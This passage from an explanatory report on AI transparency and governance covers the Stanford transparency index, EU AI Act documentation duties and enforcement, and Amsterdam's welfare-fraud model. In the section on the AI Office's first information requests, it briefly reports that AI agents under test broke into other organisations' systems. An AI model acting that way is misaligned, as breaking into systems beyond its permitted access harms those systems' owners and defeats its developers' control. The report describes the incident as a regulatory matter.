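| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company | Yes |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers | Yes |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers | No |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers | No |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers | No |

Companies are most secretive about what goes into a model and what happens after its release. They earned only 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 26% on computing power, 25% on how much people use the model and for what, and 29% on impact, which covers the products and customers that depend on the model. Ten of the 13 companies gave no figures for the energy and water that training used or the carbon it emitted. Companies did much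 better on the rules for acceptable use (69%), which they need anyway to enforce their terms.

Openness about test results falls in between. Twelve companies published scores for their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts that would let someone else repeat the tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish ability scores more readily because good scores help sell a model, whereas a published risk could help a customer who later sues.

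They give similar reasons for the silence about inputs. Copyright holders are suing several developers over training data, and companies regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. Google told the researchers that figures for computing power, combined with details of the architecture and training data, could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods.

But IBM earned all 34 points on inputs, which shows that a company can answer every question, though doing so was probably less risky for IBM than for some others. It puts the cost of building its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so the model is small by industry standards. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which may want assurance that a supplier did not train on pirated material, and IBM advertises this assurance. Writer and AI21 Labs, the next two in the table, also sell mainly to businesses. The same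 answers would be riskier for a company with a leading consumer chatbot and pending copyright suits.

### How much of the fall is real

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but each edition used a different method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same questions but asked companies to write reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's rise to this change. In 2025 the researchers changed the questions and used some reports written by companies and some they wrote themselves. They announced the 2025 result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025).

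The companies changed too. Averages for the same companies give a better comparison:

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The six companies in all three editions | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| The nine companies in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55 | 49 |

The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by six points, compared with the headline fall of 17. The rest of the headline fall comes from the change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers averaged about 22, while the five that left had averaged a little over 60 in 2024. The method of reporting also matters. Seven of the nine wrote their own reports in both years, and their average fell by only two points. Five of those seven scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer almost cancelled out their losses.

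Harder questions could explain some of these losses. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 36 were adapted and 55 were new. The researchers also raised the standard on purpose. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Answers to questions that barely changed are therefore better evidence about companies' conduct. Both editions asked for the size of the training data in almost the same words. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) reports 2.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and IBM reported 12 trillion in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed 1.2 trillion in 2024 and nothing in 2025. OpenAI had previously named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. Meta had reported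 training on 16,000 chips of a named type, but for its newer model it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of work, not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues also found no technical report for Meta's Llama 4, although the company had published a detailed one for Llama 2.

Mistral's score fell 37 points partly because the 2024 index assessed a model that anyone could download, while the 2025 index assessed one that stayed on the company's servers.

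Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. One that declined said it was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, although such companies scored highest. Several large developers, especially Meta and OpenAI, did become less open, but the headline figure greatly exaggerates the change across the industry.

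No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Wan and colleagues' paper that year. The scores describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced.

### What a point is worth

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Companies can supply facts that no search would find, and on 59% of the indicators about inputs, only company-written reports earned any points. Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. The researchers tested this second explanation with six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights or published terms of use, where writing a report should make no difference. Companies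 that wrote reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5.

That gap is proportionally much smaller than the one in the full scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. The index therefore measures both openness and willingness to fill in a long questionnaire. This flaw is partly offset because the researchers publish the completed reports, which makes the information public. But the ranking is unfair to a company that tells its customers a lot and ignores the researchers.

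A company can also earn a point with an answer that contains little information. One indicator covers what a company did in the later stages of training to reduce risks. IBM replied in a single sentence that it addresses safety risks during supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. It earned the point because its list of measures was complete. The next indicator covers which measure addresses which risk, and IBM earned that point by assigning the same technique to all seven of its risks.

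Companies can earn some points by saying they have no information. IBM earned the point for the amount of usage by explaining that its terms do not let it see how customers use Granite. Wan and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that some facts are held by another company, such as a cloud provider, and that it is useful for the public to know that. They adopted it partly as a result of talking to the developers. But the rule means that the total score no longer shows how much the public has learned. In one case, the researchers themselves seem to have mistaken an explanation for test results. They name IBM as one of three companies that published tests of how well their safety measures work, but IBM reported that it did not measure risk before applying those measures, and it got the point for explaining why.

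The index also gives credit for admitting bad practice. One indicator covers whether a company promises not to sue outside researchers who test its model in good faith, and a company would earn the point by disclosing that it has no such policy. This is reasonable in a measure of openness, because the admission tells researchers that they lack this protection. However, it also means a high score is not evidence of good conduct. IBM nevertheless reported its 95 in an article called *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* (IBM Research). The indicators cover only what a company says about its model, and accountability for what the model does is a separate principle.

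Wan and colleagues describe no step for checking that answers are true. The markers judge whether an answer meets the criterion, so a false answer with the right details could pass. IBM's answers on training show what such a check might find. The company reported that training Granite 3.0 8B took 120 days on 768 chips and used 832,102 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). But 768 chips running continuously for 120 days would supply about 2.2 million chip-hours, and the reported total is enough for only about 45 days. There may be a simple explanation, such as long pauses in the run. The marking rules did not require anyone to ask IBM about the difference, because each answer only had to satisfy its own indicator.

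However, an outsider can do this sum only because IBM published the numbers. The 2025 edition also makes test results easier to check, because a company now gets the points for repeatable tests only if it releases code and prompts that others can run. This helps with checking claims about a model's behaviour, but claims about training data or electricity would still have to be verified inside the company.

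Stanford's centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, and Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The researchers disclose these ties and say the centre's links to industry did not affect the scores. They also publish every answer with its score and the reason for it, which is better protection than their assurance because anyone who suspects favouritism can score the reports again.

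Despite these weaknesses, companies seem to disclose more when asked specific questions than when they make general promises. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included protecting their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. When the index asked companies what measures they took, 8 of 13 answered adequately, and Wan and colleagues say that some of this information was new. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of companies are not the same and a company could earn the point by admitting that it took no measures.

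The index puts little pressure on a company that does not care about its score. When it began, Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped comparison with competitors would motivate companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one. A company that declines to take part may get no score. People from Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to the Dumfries text, which calls for AI that is "transparent by design", but both companies had declined to take part in the 2025 index and were not scored. The EU has since made some disclosure a legal duty.

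### Downloadable models and open-source models

When a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without asking permission and study how it works inside. The company may still disclose little else.

The five developers of downloadable models averaged 50 on the index, and the other eight averaged 35. Among the five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models are much better known, averaged about 30. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, but the company earned no points for usage data, impact or monitoring after release. The company Writer scored 72 without releasing its models' weights.

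In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI that requires more than downloadable weights. A developer must release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all of the data, list what is publicly available or obtainable from others, and say where to get it. It need not release the data itself, which may contain private or copyrighted material.

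Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information the definition asks for. Confusingly, the page shows this finding beside the ten points of the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) older definition for software, none of which mentions training data. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence. Such a licence sets out what people may legally do with the files they receive, but it doesn't provide information the developer withheld. *open source ai discovery* found that 58% of models in a sample from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had an "unknown" licence.

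One of the index's questions is based on the same definition but covers only two of its conditions, the lists of public data and of data available from third parties. It does not require a full description of data that a company keeps to itself, so IBM was able to earn the point even though some of Granite's data sets are private. A developer could therefore earn this point without meeting OSI's definition.

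Mozilla's count of notable releases does not rule out full openness. Its introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Anyone who doubts that model's benchmark scores can search the training data for the test questions, without waiting for the developer to report any overlap.

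## Openness as a legal duty: documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of the disclosures that companies make voluntarily when they take part in Stanford's transparency index. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to write certain documents about them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that fail to do so.

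The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. The rules for general-purpose models apply to companies wherever they are headquartered, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces them. The rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

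### Four duties for every general-purpose model

The wording in force since July 2026 appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Its opening paragraph places four duties on the provider.

The provider must write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must keep this documentation up to date but has to hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks, so a regulator that never asks will not learn whether it exists.

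The provider must also inform companies that want to build the model into their own products, known as downstream providers. The information must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and allow them to meet their own duties under the Act. For example, a firm that builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's model will be responsible for the tool, but much of what it knows about the model comes from the model's provider. The model's provider may still protect its trade secrets.

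Article 53 also requires the provider to have a policy for finding and respecting copyright holders' objections to the use of their works, but does not require it to publish the policy. EU law lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has objected in advance. The objection can be made in a small file on a website that lists the pages automated programs should not access.

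Only the last duty requires a public document. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Article 53 exempts some open models from the first two duties. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and its weights and information about its architecture and usage must be public. This test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it doesn't require developers to describe the training data. However, they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, which partly makes up for the missing description. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

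Phrases such as "good understanding" and "sufficiently detailed" are norms, in van de Poel's terms, and an inspector would need something more specific. For the first two duties, much of the detail comes from a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company can demonstrate compliance by following the Code. Otherwise, it must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

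### What a developer writes down, and who may read it

The Code's chapter on transparency comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies the readers of each item. These are some of its entries:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or forbidden uses, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
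| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data, in about 300 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main steps of training, in about 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any measures to detect bias in the training data, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
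| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
| Energy used for training | To two significant figures | To two significant figures | No |

Signatories must have this information ready when they put the model on the EU market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, they must update it as the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. An investigator could then compare what a company wrote at launch with what it wrote after a complaint. The Code also commits signatories to protect the records from "unintended alterations", which covers accidents but gives weaker protection than a log the company cannot edit.

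Companies building on the model should receive the documentation meant for them without having to ask. If they need more information to understand the model or comply with the law, the provider must reply within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. Authorities must request the documentation, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for their work.

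The firm with the CV-sorting tool is the one that most needs to know whether the model's maker looked for bias in the training data, but the entry on this goes only to authorities. The firm would have to argue that the information is necessary and wait for an answer. The entry also covers measures "if any", so a provider that took none can truthfully say so in one sentence.

The form has no entry for test results, although Article 53 includes "the results of its evaluation" in the technical documentation. A provider that filled in every box would still have to record its results elsewhere. The public does not see the form unless the provider publishes it, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider doing so. Article 53 therefore mostly requires openness towards officials and business customers.

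### Additions for models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the four extra duties for providers of such models, and Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists them. The provider must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. It must assess and reduce risks from developing, selling or using the model that could affect the EU as a whole. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity.

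Article 55 serves responsibility more than openness, because it requires a company to act, whereas Article 53 mostly requires the company to describe what it has done. Both articles still depend on records. Signatories to the Code's chapter on safety and security must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when this is needed to reduce risks.

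### High-risk systems and the missing standards

The Act's most detailed duties apply to systems whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or assists in robotic surgery. The last column is an interpretation, because the Act does not sort these duties by principle.

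| Stage | Duty | What the provider must do | Principle it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, then throughout | Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and repeat this over the system's life | Responsibility |
| Development | Data governance (Article 10) | Check that data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for bias | Fairness |
| Development | Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Describe the system before it goes on the market, and keep the description for ten years | Openness, towards authorities |
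| All four stages | Quality management (Article 17) | Write down procedures for complying, including which staff answer for what | Responsibility |
| Deployment | Event logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Responsibility, and integrity of records |
| Monitoring | Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse evidence on performance in use, following a written plan | Responsibility |
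| Monitoring | Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Notify the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident | Integrity, in the sense of honesty |

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and to send the results to the national authority. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

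These duties come much closer to meeting the six-part test than the Dumfries principles do. They specify who must act and what record to keep, and a provider that breaks them can be fined. The outside check is the weakest part because, for most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider itself assesses compliance before the system goes on sale. A national authority may look at the file later.

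None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reports that the European Parliament and EU ministers formally adopted the law in June 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

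One reason was the lack of technical standards. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure, and Article 10 does not define how representative data must be. The Act leaves much of this to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline.

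When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it wrote that consultations had revealed problems that "could jeopardise the effective entry into application of key provisions". These included late standards and national governments that had not yet appointed their authorities. The Commission wanted the start date to depend partly on when standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if the standards are unfinished.

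A provider can legally comply without a standard, but it has to defend its own reading of "appropriate", and a small company may not know whether it has done enough until an authority disagrees. That is a fair argument for delaying the duties, but the delay leaves people such as job applicants without these protections for another 16 months. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly, so the delay could keep a hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 outside the rules for years.

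### What companies published about their training data

The public summary is the only Article 53 document whose quality outsiders can judge. The requirement applies to models released since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The template has three parts: general information about the provider and model, a list of data sources, and how the provider handled copyright objections and illegal content. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* notes that the provider must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model.

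The template is a compromise. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the think tank Open Future, criticizes the AI Office for accepting broad ranges for the size of data sets instead of the precise figures Open Future had proposed. Providers can also disclose less about data they license than about data they take from the web.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, tested how well providers had filled in the template for these summaries. They divided the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to important questions. Transparency scores reflect whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, while usefulness scores reflect whether a reader can find and understand it.

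In January 2026 they searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. In the same period Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised Google's description of the data behind Gemini 3 Pro, which included material that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, all from smaller organisations, and a similar document from Microsoft:

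| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash, a Polish project) | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft's document shows how a company can complete a field in the template without answering the question. The field calls for a yes or no on one use of public data, but Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as its legal summary, so the low grade does not establish a breach.

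The scores are rough. One evaluator marked each summary and a second checked the marks, so the two were less likely to disagree than if they had marked it independently. The evaluators had no access to the training data, so they could not tell whether a clear and complete answer was true. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, but Bielik's section scores for usefulness average about 83%, not the 71% they report. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but Phi-4 is far enough behind for the gap to be real.

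By August, large companies including Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had published summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 in total five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The duty had existed for a year, so the approaching threat of fines probably explains part of the increase. New model releases probably explain some of it too.

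The grades were worse than in January. The 38 summaries that the lab graded mostly got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, although the contents differ between versions. The template calls for a list of the websites that the provider crawled itself, but no provider gave one. Mistral did not name its crawler, so a website owner would not know which program to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Google covered a family of models in one document, even where the training differed significantly, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family.

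The lab also believes that 20 models lack a summary they should have. It found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and it found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. Some of these cases depend on whether a provider needs a new summary for a model that differs little from an earlier one, which is legally unsettled. The grades also measure more than compliance, because the researchers in the January study counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that went further than the law requires. But a summary without a list of websites omits something the template requires.

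### The first requests for information

The AI Office can now follow up such gaps by demanding documents, testing a model, ordering changes or restricting a model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan adds that refusing an information request is itself punishable, and the Act treats incorrect or misleading replies the same way. The Act therefore makes integrity, in the sense of honesty towards a regulator, legally enforceable.

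The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler describes supervision until then as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models, which give it sources of information besides the providers.

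Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some makers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name, had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine.

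OpenAI and Anthropic were the first recipients the Commission named publicly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that Virkkunen disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. The requests followed incidents that summer in which AI agents the two companies were testing broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By late November, Uuk reports, it had requested further details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments.

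The requests have not yet led to a penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission said it had still only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The outcome of the copyright questions to the other companies is not public.

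The case against OpenAI and Anthropic would also test how far the Act applies to model development. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports that view, because it includes risks from "the development" of a model. If the exemption applies, the provider's strongest duties would start too late to cover some of its most dangerous experiments.

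### Paperwork, trade secrets and checking

The published summaries partly support the start-up developers who rated the value of documentation as "negligible". The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. A summary hedged throughout with "may" takes staff time to write and gives rights holders nothing to act on. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups that want stronger enforcement argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

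But an authority needs the declarations before it can verify them. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of data. Suppose a provider reports 73 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which are sample figures from the form. Its training would then have taken about

6 × (7.3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 operations,

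which is below the 10^25 that triggers Article 55. If the provider had really used 30 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25, and the extra duties would apply. To hide this, it would have to falsify the data size, the computation, the chip-days and the energy so that all four still agreed. The AI Office receives all of these figures. If they did not fit together, as with IBM's chip-hours, it could demand an explanation.

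The same calculation shows how confidentiality limits outside checks. A national authority would learn only that the model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 20 trillion tokens. Its estimate would run from 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a range that spans the threshold. The public would have even less information and could not do the calculation.

Giving different readers different information answers much of the objection about trade secrets. The precise figures a competitor would want go only to the AI Office, on request, and the Act requires officials to keep them confidential and secure. A leak is still possible, and a company may reasonably worry about storing its methods in one more place. That risk calls for good security at the AI Office but hardly justifies keeping no records.

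The objection is stronger against the public summary, since a rival could learn something from a list of crawled websites. But a company may also want to leave the list out because it would help copyright holders sue. The AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources now at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Rauer, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, sees "a genuine conflict of interests" between companies that need huge amounts of data and the people who own rights in it. Helping those people enforce their rights is one of the summary's stated purposes, so the risk of a lawsuit cannot by itself justify leaving the list out.

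Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* argues that cost is also a weak excuse for the largest companies, because much smaller developers have published good summaries. Those developers did have less to lose from disclosure, since the makers of Apertus already release their training data and Bria AI trains only on licensed material, about which the template requires little.

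It is uncertain whether the AI Office will check the summaries closely. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says that the Commission will not audit the training content itself, although it can act on complaints and on warnings from its scientific panel. It could therefore easily penalise a provider for leaving a box blank, but might never discover a false entry. Outsiders cannot see the confidential documentation, so they will know whether it is better than the public summaries only if the AI Office reports what it finds.

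## Fairness in design: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, but it does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable. Amsterdam officials had to make both decisions when they built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. They began designing it in 2019, tested it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

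Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, in a scandal involving a risk-profiling algorithm. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam tried to do better by following the usual advice on responsible AI.

Three news organisations, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, investigated the model. Their main article is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave them its code and several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from releasing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead wrote tests, officials ran them on the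 real data, and the city sent back totals, which the journalists had to trust. They also learned that the city could no longer reproduce its split of the data into training and test sets, so even a well-documented project lacked a record that an auditor would need.

### The model and its training data

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payment may be delayed while they do so. In more than half of these cases, investigators find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that the city may then have "wrongly harassed people".

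Smart Check was meant to take over from caseworkers the first selection of applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding a real problem, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so that staff could see what raised or lowered a score. The 15 variables included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Any score above 0.56 flagged the application for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

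Smart Check's designers left out gender, nationality and eventually age. They also avoided postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) explains such choices by attributing bias in many cases to models' use of sensitive information such as age or gender. However, the first version of Smart Check was biased even though it did not use nationality or gender.

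The training data offer a likely explanation. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, nearly all of people whom somebody had already suspected. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn those mistakes as facts about the group. The label also covered incorrect applications in general, so it was a poor indicator of fraud.

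### What the welfare clients wanted

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the city should stop. Its members argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the lack of democratic control.

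The developers responded by cutting the number of variables and removing age. The project page on openresearch.amsterdam, a website for research about the city, calls citizen participation "crucial" to the model's development. But the council had advised against the project, and the city used that advice to improve it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the project from the start.

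An advisory body cannot expect a veto, but officials can easily meet a duty to consult if they may keep only the suggestions that leave their plan intact. The city could have promised to publish an answer to each objection and to let elected councillors vote before any live test. Instead, councillors first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

Amsterdam has abolished the Participation Council. In the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), the city cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and says it is preparing a new one. No evidence links the abolition to the dispute over Smart Check.

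Better safeguards might not have gained the recipients' support. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city first ran the model in May 2022, on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge whether the model treated groups equally, the city had to decide what should be equal. Lighthouse Reports worked out four common measures for the first version:

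| Measure | What should be equal across groups | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants whom the model flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants not needing investigation whom the model flags anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

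The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants on both false positive measures and on statistical parity, the idea behind the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits. It was slightly unfair to Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more often mistakes.

The city chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The false positive share was also practical, because the city could calculate it by re-examining only the people the model had flagged, without finding out how many of the others had made mistakes.

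However, the false positive share can hide a good deal of unfairness. Suppose 900 of a group's 1,000 applicants need investigating and the model flags all 1,000. Every blameless person in the group has been flagged, yet the false positive share is only 10%. The effect in Amsterdam was similar but smaller. The false positive share was about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, but the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would probably care more about the false positive rate, which measures how often blameless people are flagged.

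### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why a model usually cannot satisfy all these measures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, and Chouldechova showed that they had to be, using this equation:

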